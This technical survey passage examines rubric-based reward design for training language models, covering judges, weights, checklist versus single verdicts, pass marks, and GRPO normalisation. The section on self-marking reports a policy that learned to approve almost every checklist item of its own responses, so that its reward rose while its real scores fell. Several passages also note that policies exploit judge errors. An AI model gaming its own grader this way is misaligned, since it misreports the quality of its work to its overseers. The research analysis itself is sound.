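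The weights can follow a written scale. In *MoReBench* (2025), +3 marks a criterion without which the response is fundamentally flawed, +1 a nice-to-have detail, and −3 an error that makes the response actively harmful. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking weights against a panel of experts. One of its tests measures how much of the score a response keeps after failing one criterion that the experts consider necessary. In the warfarin example, a response that does everything else right but never mentions bleeding keeps 9/14, or 0.64, which suggests that that criterion's weight of 5 is too low. Penalties can also be too low. According to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), rubrics tend to list many things to include and few to avoid, so adding content usually raises the score.

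Dash and colleagues give the judge the prompt, the response and one criterion, and ask for "yes" or "no". *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses one call per criterion but asks for a short justification. With 16 responses to a prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, this takes 120 calls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the judge mark all the criteria in one call, which would reduce the number to 16. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows partial credit on criteria that need interpretation, which the judge can mark 0, 0.5 or 1.

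### What prompt-specific rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues tested several rewards by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Reward | What the judge sees besides prompt and response | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Nothing | One mark from 1 to 10 |
| Rating against a reference | A reference answer | One mark from 1 to 10 |
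| Generic criteria | Four criteria that are the same for every prompt | Unweighted fraction |
| Weighted sum | The prompt's own rubric | Weights of 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (pitfall) |
| Overall mark | The prompt's own rubric | One mark from 1 to 10 |

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The overall mark did best, with reported relative gains over direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A 7% relative gain on an accuracy of 35% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The overall mark had only a small lead over rating against a reference. The weighted sum did worse than the overall mark, and the generic criteria did poorly because they missed what each prompt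 required.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use the overall mark.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
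| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer improved the score by about 8 points over direct rating, and so did a rubric written without the reference. A rubric based on the reference added another 4 points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric variant significantly beats rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. A developer with good reference answers can therefore get about two thirds of the full improvement by showing them to the judge.

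The details of the weighting seem to matter little. The model scored 37.2% with all criteria and importance labels, 37.2% without the pitfall criteria, and 38.8% without the importance labels. With only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9%. Gaps of a point or two are weak evidence, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in the other.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so some of the improvement may reflect what this judge scores highly rather than better medical answers. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because it has fixed answers. Policies can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with a panel of stronger judges on about 17% of medical criteria.

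Rubrics should help small judges most, since a small model may fail to notice what is missing from an answer but still recognise it when told what to look for. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 pairs, each with a good medical answer and a deliberately worsened copy. The rubric helped judges of every size choose the good answer, and the smallest judges gained most. The results were less regular when they used the judges for training:

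| Judge | Overall mark with rubric | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points from the rubric, but the next smallest gained only 0.1. Rubrics are also supposed to make the choice of judge matter less. The scores span a slightly narrower range with rubrics, 2.9 points instead of 3.4, but four runs are too few to confirm this effect.

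### Many small verdicts or one large one

Why might separate marks be more reliable than one verdict? Dash and colleagues give an argument from averaging. Take a response that fails its prompt, so that a perfect judge of the whole response would give it 0. A judge that says "yes" or "no" to the whole response, and correctly rejects failures with probability $q$, has an expected squared error of $1-q$. Now let the judge mark $K$ criteria separately and average the marks. Suppose it accepts criteria that the response meets with probability $p'$ and rejects criteria that the response does not meet with probability $q'$. If the response meets a share $s$ of the criteria, the average mark has an expected value of $1-q'+(p'+q'-1)s$. If the judge's errors are independent, its variance is at most $1/(4K)$. The checklist is therefore closer to the strict verdict whenever

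$$\bigl(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\,s\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1-q.$$

Adding criteria reduces the variance term but not the partial credit. Dash and colleagues measured $q = 0.66$, $q' = 0.72$ and $p' = 0.87$ for a judge with 20 billion parameters. For a response that meets one of three criteria, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.34, so the checklist is more accurate. For one that meets two of three, the left side rises to 0.54, so the single verdict is more accurate. The checklist is better for successful responses, because the judge accepted 87% of satisfied criteria but only 48% of fully successful responses. Averaging helps less if the judge tends to make the same mistake on several criteria.

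Dash and colleagues tested this on instructions that a program can check exactly, such as length limits and forbidden words, but hid the program's verdicts from the policy during training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight questions, and the reward was the fraction of questions that the judge answered "yes". The policy, Command R7B, initially scored 73.89 on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with such instructions.

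| Judge | Checklist | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 84.20 | 80.80 |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.00 | 85.58 |

The checklist clearly helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. Training on the exact program's verdicts gave a score of 88.92, so both judges recovered most of the possible gain. Imitating the 120-billion-parameter model's responses gave 81.93. It also lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 87.6% to 83.6%, while training with the 20-billion-parameter judge raised it to 89.6%. Dash and colleagues tested one policy and report only the best run over several learning rates for each setting, so the 0.58 advantage of a single verdict over the checklist is probably not meaningful.

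The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the quality of the judge. These scores are from an earlier point in training, after 200 steps:

| Who wrote the checklist | 20-billion judge | 120-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| Nobody (the exact constraints stored with the prompt) | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Poor checklists leave out some of the user's requirements or add ones the user never set, such as that the response be engaging. They can also combine two requirements in one question, so a judge has no way to mark a response that meets only one of them.

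### Paying only for complete answers

For instructions like these, users often want every requirement met. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, therefore trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an all-or-nothing reward, and compared that reward with the fraction of criteria met and with the average of the two. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. The table gives pass rates for complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions that a developer sets in a system prompt.

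| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but some of the results in the table are odd. The fraction reward lowered the pass rate on complex requests by 11 points but raised it on earlier instructions by 13, more than the all-or-nothing reward did. The bottom row lists an average of 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8, so one of the numbers in that row must be wrong. The mixed reward may therefore have done worst, not second best.

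He and colleagues suggest that the fraction of criteria met is a noisier reward because the judge can be wrong about each criterion. This is hard to reconcile with the averaging argument, because the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same marks and a single error can change it. If a judge marks each of ten satisfied criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes a perfect response only about 60% of the time. Their other explanation is more convincing: the all-or-nothing reward matches the way the benchmark scores responses. The policy also passed about half of the benchmark's prompts before training, so many groups contain both passes and failures, and partial credit adds little. Partial credit should matter more when the policy almost never meets every criterion.

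*Autorubric* (2026) trained a smaller model with a fractional reward on the complex requests from the same benchmark. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. This shows that partial credit can improve partial scores, but the paper had no all-or-nothing run for comparison.

A reward can also give 1 to a response that meets every criterion and $\beta s$ to any other response, where $s$ is the fraction of criteria met and $\beta$ is less than 1. Dash and colleagues use this reward when the policy scores its own responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is identical to the mixed reward of He and colleagues. A response that meets two of three criteria then earns 0.33 instead of 0.67, so meeting the remaining criterion adds twice as much as the other two earn together.

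### A judge that sees the source

Some criteria require knowledge that the judge may not have. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge the source document as well as the rubric. They used a language model to analyse roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a collection of the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. For each document, the model wrote questions, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The rubric lists required elements and expected terms for each criterion, so the judge can award part of its weight. During training, the judge receives the passage but the policy receives only the question, so the policy can't earn marks by copying from the passage.

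They also work out how uneven weights affect noise. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the noise as much as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

equally weighted criteria would. Weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4 are worth 3.6 equal criteria. Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 are worth only 1.6, because one mark nearly decides the score.

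Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 26.1% of the available marks on held-out questions before training and 71.7% after training with GRPO. It earned 41.8% when trained instead to imitate answers from the same documents. The same judge model scored answers in both training and testing, so this gap could partly reflect what that judge rewards. Tests with fixed answers are more informative, and accuracy on them rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

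The GPQA gain is the largest of these, but the untrained model was doing no better than guessing on the four-option questions, so some of the improvement could come from handling the multiple-choice format better. Bhattarai and colleagues present it as evidence from a single run and did not test the effect of the hidden passage separately. Giving the judge a hidden passage still makes sense for technical subjects, because the judge can use a document instead of relying on its memory. The drawback in training is that a rubric may reward details that nobody could infer from the question. Since all the weights are positive, a wrong guess also loses no points unless a criterion specifically covers it.

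### When the policy marks its own work

Running a separate judge takes a lot of compute, so Dash and colleagues also let the policy mark its own responses. In the simplest version, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps while the reward rose. The model had started to answer "yes" to almost every checklist question. The same parameters write and mark the responses, so an update can raise the reward by making the model either a better writer or a more lenient judge. The model is also likely to overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. A frozen copy of the original model can't become a more lenient judge, but a policy trained with one ended at 73.83 on IFEval, no better than where it started.

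The stabilised version, Soft-SVeRL, adds several safeguards:

- **Repeated marking.** The model marks each criterion several times and counts it as met only if at least 75% of the answers are "yes".
- **Training as a judge.** The model also earns a reward for matching known labels on a fixed set of examples. The program adds recent responses to this training when the repeated marks mostly agree.
- **A penalty for leniency.** When a response fails at least one criterion, the update makes "yes" less likely on every criterion of that response that received any "yes" answers.

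The penalty is imprecise, because a response that meets five of six criteria deserves five "yes" answers and the update discourages all five. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better, raising the IFEval score after 100 steps from 74.77 to 75.56. Adding recent responses raised it to 76.27, and marking each criterion eight times instead of three raised it to 77.02. The model improved by about 3 points overall, compared with 10 or 11 for the longer runs with separate judges. The design also depends on the fixed labels, because labels that come from the model's own marks can repeat its mistakes. Self-marking avoids running a second model, but it still needs outside evidence about which marks are right.

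### What a single learned score offers

The older alternative is a scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one, so that

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_a)-r(y_b))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the difference between two scores affects this probability, so a score of 2 has no fixed meaning, whereas 11/14 on a rubric corresponds to particular criteria that a person can check.

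A reward model needs no new criteria for each prompt and scores a response in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. It also rarely gives two different responses the same score, while the four criteria in the warfarin example allow only 13 totals. Its most important advantage is that it can learn preferences that people can easily express by choosing but find hard to list, such as which of two stories has the better voice. Bhattarai and colleagues accept that rubrics are the wrong tool when quality is "genuinely holistic" or when only experts could specify the criteria.

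Reward models need many comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that they tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the developer can't trace the error to a criterion and rewrite it. None of the experiments by Gunjal, He, Dash, Bhattarai and their colleagues included a reward model trained on human choices as a baseline, so they don't show that rubrics beat a good reward model. They do support using rubrics over asking a judge for an unguided rating, at least in medicine.

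## How the gaps between scores shape the update

Graded scores seldom tie, so most groups contain at least a tiny difference for training to act on. How much that difference changes the policy depends on how the optimiser turns scores into advantages.

One might expect a large gap to count for more than a small one, and in the usual training objective it does. Developers often maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this training. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the well-known solution:

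$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y,x)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the higher-scoring one's probability relative to the other by about 1.1, and a difference of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score by ten changes the relative probabilities because it widens the gaps.

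### Small gaps at full strength

Group standardisation removes this difference between large and small gaps. Take the rewards 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.5025 and their standard deviation 0.00433. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the standard deviation and the distances from the mean are all exactly a hundred times as large. The ratios are the same, so both groups get the advantages 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. In general, for any $\lambda > 0$ and any $c$,

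$$\frac{(\lambda r_i + c) - \operatorname{mean}(\lambda r + c)}{\operatorname{std}(\lambda r + c)} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

The squared advantages also add up to $G$ in every group whose scores differ, however slightly. Many programs add a small constant to the denominator, but this hardly helps. A typical value of 0.0001 only lowers the top advantage in the example from 1.73 to 1.69.

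A full-strength update is useful if the 0.51 marks a real improvement that would otherwise barely affect training. But if a judge scores the same answer 0.50 once and 0.51 the next time, the update is just as large and its direction is arbitrary. Such random errors partly cancel over many groups, though they make training noisier. Consistent errors don't cancel, so if a grader adds 0.01 for a longer answer and the four answers are otherwise equally good, the update depends entirely on length.

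### Why right-or-wrong marks limit the problem

For a given group size, the standard deviation of binary rewards is either zero or above a fixed minimum. In a group of eight with at least one correct and one incorrect response, it lies between 0.354 and 0.535 (with $G-1$ in its denominator). The divisor therefore varies by a factor of at most 1.51, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. For an even group size, this maximum factor is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, or about 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64.

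Bay and Yearick derive an identity that explains why the division is fairly harmless here. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average gradient terms of the correct and incorrect responses, and let $\sigma$ be the group's standard deviation. The GRPO update for one prompt is then exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

With centring only, the factor is $\sigma^2$. A group of eight with four right answers therefore gets 2.3 times the weight of a group with one, compared with 1.5 times when the scores are also divided by their standard deviation. In both cases, the update contrasts right answers with wrong ones, so it can't magnify a trivial difference in score.

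Fractional rewards have no such floor. Li and colleagues train models to recommend films, books and music in response to requests that people posted on Reddit. The model writes a list of 20 titles, and one way to score a title is the fraction of the people answering the request who named it. Suppose 40 people answered. At one position in the list, seven of eight rollouts have a title that nobody named, and the eighth has a title that one person named. The eighth gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get zero. After standardisation, the title with one vote gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 people had named it. The paper's Proposition 2 states that, in general, when rewards come in steps of $1/n$, group standardisation can amplify one person's vote $n$-fold.

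In one of Li and colleagues' runs on fractional rewards, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged. Its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the same kind of reward with an added control on list length, did as well as one trained on 0/1 rewards. Li and colleagues therefore describe the proposition as a worst case, not a typical outcome. The two runs differed in both model and length settings, so it is unclear what kept the second one stable.

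A more systematic test varied how many people's answers went into the reward. Averaging over more people makes the reward depend less on whose answer the program happened to draw, but it also makes the gaps between possible rewards smaller. The table shows the percentage of people's suggested titles that the 2-billion-parameter model included in its lists for validation requests.

| People averaged | Same fixed divisor for every group | Group standardisation |
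|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.52 | 24.00 |
| 2 | 24.00 | 24.26 |
| 4 | 24.67 | 24.65 |
| All | 24.86 | 23.68 |

More averaging always helped with a fixed divisor, but with group standardisation, going from averaging four people to averaging everyone lowered performance by about a point. Li and colleagues think the finer steps probably caused the drop, and that a sampling rule that picked requests with many replies more often made it worse. When they sampled every request equally, the fractional reward did well again even with standardisation. So the amplification can do real damage, but apparently only when very fine gradations are common in training.

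### When the better answer loses

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which answers training favours. With two rollouts, the mean lies halfway between the scores and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are 0.50 and 0.51 or 0 and 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that only the sign of the difference affects the advantages in this case.

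Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign*, a method for selecting training problems by their gradients, that standardising binary rewards changes the size of a problem's expected update but not its direction. They also give a counterexample for other rewards. A policy chooses with equal probability among three answers that earn 0, 1 and 3. The average is 4/3, so the answer that earns 1 should become less likely. But when answers are sampled in pairs and each pair's rewards are standardised, every win and loss counts equally. This answer beats one rival as often as it loses to the other, so the two effects cancel. The expected update to the three answers' logits is proportional to (−4, −1, 5) without dividing by the standard deviation and to (−2, 0, 2) with it.

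In that example the best answer still gains. It need not. Suppose that one type of answer always scores 0.6, while another scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 otherwise. The second type has the higher average, 0.64. Now compare one answer of each type:

| Score of the second type | Probability | Advantage of the steady type, standardised | Advantage of the steady type, centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
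| 0.4 | 0.6 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Average | | +0.2 | −0.02 |

The steady answer wins 60% of the pairs, so standardisation reinforces it, even though the other type has a higher average reward. With centring only, the size of the steady answer's occasional large losses also counts, so training favours the other type. Dividing by the standard deviation made Ye and colleagues' forecasters overconfident for a related reason.

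Larger groups help only up to a point. If the policy writes both types equally often, the steady type still gains in groups of four, but the two effects almost cancel in groups of eight. In very large groups, the standard deviation barely varies between groups, so dividing by it no longer changes the direction. But if the policy rarely writes the second type, most groups that include it have only one such response. When the other scores are all equal, that response gets an advantage of the same size however much its score differs, so the result is the same as with pairs. A developer may well prefer steady answers to a higher average, but that preference belongs in the score, where it doesn't depend on group size.

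### Partial credit or a pass mark

A pass mark would avoid most of these problems, since it turns any graded score into a binary one. It also removes credit for near misses, which helps when an incomplete answer is useless. The main drawback is that in more groups, every response gets the same reward.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often all the responses to a prompt get the same score and so give no training signal. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with four responses per prompt. In one run, 69% of the 800 logged groups gave no signal. Every response was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in about 14%. This is more than the model's average accuracy would suggest. If a model solved every problem a quarter of the time, only 32% of groups would give no signal. Real success rates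 cluster near 0 and 1, which makes groups with identical scores far more common.

Their remedy keeps the binary reward $r$ but drops the comparison with the group:

$$A = 2r - 1.$$

A correct response always gets +1 and an incorrect one −1. When all four responses in a group fail, training makes each of them less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other responses, some of which may be correct. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, training on these all-wrong groups raises the chance that at least one response in a group succeeds.

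| Responses per prompt | Group standardisation | Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, averaged over five to seven runs. Accuracy before training was 25.5%. The paper calls its baseline DrGRPO, but this version does divide by the standard deviation. With groups of four responses, the difference is very large, though the runs with fixed advantages varied widely, from 64.6% to 90.1%. Doubling the group size closed most of the gap, which fits the explanation that silent groups were limiting training.

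However, the starting accuracy is oddly low. An older Llama model of similar size scored 84.5% on the same test before Bhattarai and colleagues trained it. If many early failures shared a fault, such as the wrong answer format, making wrong answers less likely would correct it quickly. On a problem the model cannot solve, ruling out four wrong answers gives little guidance on finding the right one. The method may therefore help less on hard problems than these figures suggest.

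A graded reward can provide that guidance by ranking the failures, but only if it separates them clearly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards among responses that the policy is likely to write. This is different from the noise in the updates, which developers want to keep low. For training without division by the group's standard deviation, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

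$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If the gaps shrink by a factor of about 32, the variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and this minimum time grows tenfold. The proof assumes very small learning steps and exact gradients, but Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with its result.

Ranking every pair of responses correctly doesn't prevent the slowdown. For a simplified policy, they show that a reward model with perfect rankings can improve the policy arbitrarily more slowly than a far less accurate one, if the gaps between its scores are small enough. In their experiments, training on a proxy with more widely spread scores sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward. The spread of the scores also depends on the policy. A caption grader might separate poor captions well but give almost the same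 score to all competent ones, so it would become less useful as the policy improved. A pass mark that the policy almost never reaches has the same problem from the start, since nearly every response earns 0.

The evidence for pass marks comes mostly from tasks where the policy already succeeds fairly often, as it did when He and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit. Li and colleagues compared a reward equal to the fraction of people who named a title with one that gave 1 to any title someone had named and 0 to the rest. Over three pairs of runs, the two rewards performed about the same, with a difference of 0.08 points and an interval from −0.45 to +0.29.

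That 0/1 reward is very lenient, because one vote out of 40 is enough to pass. Both rewards count everyone's suggestions rather than one person's at a time, which cut the share of comparisons with no signal from 55% to 12% at the start of training. A low threshold may therefore provide most of the benefit of grading if the policy can reach it. For tasks where every attempt fails even a lenient test, the case for partial credit is still stronger.

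Sampling more responses until some groups were mixed was a poor substitute in this experiment. When Li and colleagues added this filtering to the one-person-at-a-time reward, each step took about three times as long and the final score rose by only 0.23 points, within the margin of error.

### Keeping the gaps in proportion

Several methods keep graded scores without training on every small gap at full strength. The table gives the advantage of the first response in each group. The batch-level figures assume a standard deviation of 0.25 across all rewards in the training batch. For the last column, a program rounds each score to the nearest 0.25 and then standardises the rounded scores.

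| Rewards | Group standardisation | Centring only | Batch-level scale | Rounded to quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.63, 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

Centring only is the one option here that guarantees an update in the right direction on average for any reward, as Yang, Du and colleagues show. Its drawback is that learning is slow when scores lie close together, as Razin and colleagues describe. A developer can compensate by multiplying every reward by a constant, but this doesn't help prompts whose gaps are small compared with those of other prompts. With binary rewards, centring only also gives rare successes less weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while centring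 only made almost no progress on them.

A batch-level scale subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a batch held 384 lists and each group only eight, so a single group hardly affected the divisor. Large gaps keep their weight relative to small ones, and the divisor adjusts as scores spread out or bunch together during training. (It needs more care when the batch mixes tasks whose scores have different ranges.)

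The batch-level scale showed no clear advantage over group standardisation. With the 2-billion-parameter model and equal sampling of requests, group standardisation reached 22.53% on both rewards, while the batch-level scale reached 21.95% on the fractional reward and 21.84% on the 0/1 reward. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, tested only on the 0/1 reward, showed no clear difference between the two methods. A batch-level scale is therefore easier to justify as a safeguard against amplifying tiny gaps than as a way to raise the average result.

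Coarser marks limit the amplification. If marks between 0 and 1 come in steps of $\delta$, the smallest gap is amplified at most $1/\delta$ times as much as a full gap, by the same reasoning as in the example with 40 voters. The limit is 4 for quarters and 100 for hundredths. Rounding also creates ties, some of which discard useful information. In the second row of the table, 0.3 and 0.2 both become 0.25. Small differences still matter at the boundaries between marks. In the last row, 0.63 rounds up to 0.75 while 0.62 rounds down to 0.5, so a difference of 0.01 again gets full strength. Pass marks have the same weakness at their single boundary. Coarse marks work best when their steps match differences that the grader can reliably detect, which a developer can check by having the grader score the same responses several times.

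## Putting different tasks on a common reward scale

Centring scores without dividing by their standard deviation keeps small gaps small, which works well when all the scores come from one task. But many policies train on several tasks at once, and the typical spread of scores differs between tasks. Suppose a batch contains captions and maths problems, with four responses to each prompt. A typical caption group earns 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical maths group earns 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With centring only, the caption advantages are ±0.05 and the maths advantages are ±0.5, so the maths problems produce updates ten times as large.

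The developer may not have meant maths to count for more. The caption grader may use only a narrow part of its range, so that 0.70 marks a clearly better caption than 0.60. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives ±1 on both tasks, but it does the same for a gap of 0.01. Researchers have also tried dividing by the spread of scores across a whole task, applying a fixed curve to each dataset's scores, and replacing scores with ranks.

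### One divisor for each task

EMA-GRPO, the method in *OneThinker*, still subtracts the mean of the prompt's own group, but all prompts from a task $\tau$ share one divisor:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sigma_\tau}.$$

EMA stands for exponential moving average. At each step $t$, the program takes all the rewards $R$ that the task produced in the current batch and updates two running averages, one of the rewards and one of their squares:

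$$m_1(t) = \beta\, m_1(t-1) + (1-\beta)\operatorname{mean}(R),$$

$$m_2(t) = \beta\, m_2(t-1) + (1-\beta)\operatorname{mean}(R^2), \qquad \sigma_\tau = \sqrt{m_2(t) - m_1(t)^2}.$$

The decay factor $\beta$ is 0.99. The paper prints $\operatorname{mean}(R)$ in both updates, but the second should almost certainly use $\operatorname{mean}(R^2)$. As printed, the two averages would be equal, and $\sigma_\tau$ would be the square root of $m_1 - m_1^2$. The misprint makes no difference for rewards of 0 and 1, which don't change when squared. But the rewards for outlining an object in a video can add up to 4, and an average of 2 would require the square root of −2.

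Group standardisation gives tiny gaps extra weight, and centring alone lets tasks with widely spread rewards dominate. The shared divisor is meant to correct both problems. With one divisor per task, a caption group with gaps of 0.10 still gets advantages ten times as large as a group with gaps of 0.01, while the caption task as a whole gains weight relative to maths.

*OneThinker* compares the three methods on the same model and data. The table gives average scores out of 100.

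| Training | Questions | Events in time | Objects in images | Events in time and space | Tracking | Outlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67.0 | 31.8 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| Group standardisation | 67.2 | 46.9 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Centring only (Dr. GRPO) | 67.6 | 46.3 | 88.2 | 34.0 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| EMA-GRPO | 69.8 | 49.7 | 89.2 | 38.1 | 73.0 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO beats the better of the two alternatives in all six columns, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. There are no repeat runs, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent lead.

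The explanation for the lead is less convincing. According to *OneThinker*, centring alone should let sparse rewards, such as those for maths, crowd out graded ones, such as box overlap. Yet switching from group standardisation to centring alone raised scores for tracking by 2.3 points and for finding objects in images by 1.7, and both tasks use graded rewards. Outlining has the largest maximum reward, so centring alone should have favoured it, but its score fell to 61.2, below the model's score before reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. All three runs presumably used the same penalty, and the size of the advantages determines how much they count against it.

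The method also equalises tasks less fully than it seems to. The rewards that go into $\sigma_\tau$ come from many prompts, so the divisor includes differences between prompts as well as differences within a group:

$$\sigma_\tau^2 \approx \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance of the group means}.$$

Suppose some pictures are much harder to describe than others, so the average caption score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.12. The divisor is then $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.12^2} = 0.13$, and the caption advantages are ±0.38. If the policy solves every maths problem about half the time, the maths advantages are ±1. The tenfold difference has shrunk to a factor of 2.6.

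*OpenVLThinkerV2* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of EMA-GRPO that would avoid this. It uses a running average of the individual groups' standard deviations, so the caption divisor would be 0.05 and the advantages ±1. The two formulas can give quite different results, and anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between them.

A running average also reacts slowly. With $\beta = 0.99$, the weight of old rewards halves about every 69 steps. If a task's spread suddenly drops from 0.4 to 0.2 while its mean stays the same, the estimate 69 steps later is still about 0.32, so the advantages are more than a third too small. Hu and colleagues raise this objection and add that one unusually high reward can inflate the average and weaken later updates. This inflation seems minor for scores with an upper limit, because a single batch contributes only 1% of the average. Early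 in training, before the estimate has settled, advantages can instead be too large, so *OneThinker* limits them to between −5 and 5.

Within a task, EMA-GRPO multiplies every centred score by nearly the same number, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher or the relative sizes of the gaps between answers. Like centring alone, it favours answers with a higher average reward. It enlarges a narrow spread of scores whether that spread reflects real differences in quality or is mostly noise.

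### A fixed curve for each dataset

*MedGRPO* (Su, Choudhuri et al., 2025) trains a model to answer questions about medical videos from eight sources. Its tasks include drawing boxes around surgical instruments, timing actions and writing captions. Some datasets are much harder than others. For instrument boxes, the median overlap with the reference was about 0.5 on CoPESD but about 0.12 on EgoSurgery. Su and colleagues argue that the easy dataset keeps earning higher rewards, so training concentrates on it and neglects the hard one.

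Their remedy passes each score $x$ through an S-shaped logistic curve before it reaches the optimiser:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-k\,\dfrac{x - \text{median}}{\text{IQR}}\right)}.$$

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the scores. Su and colleagues measure the median and IQR separately for each combination of dataset and task, using the model's predictions before reinforcement learning. The slope $k$ is 3. A median answer earns 0.5 on every dataset, a property they call "median fairness".

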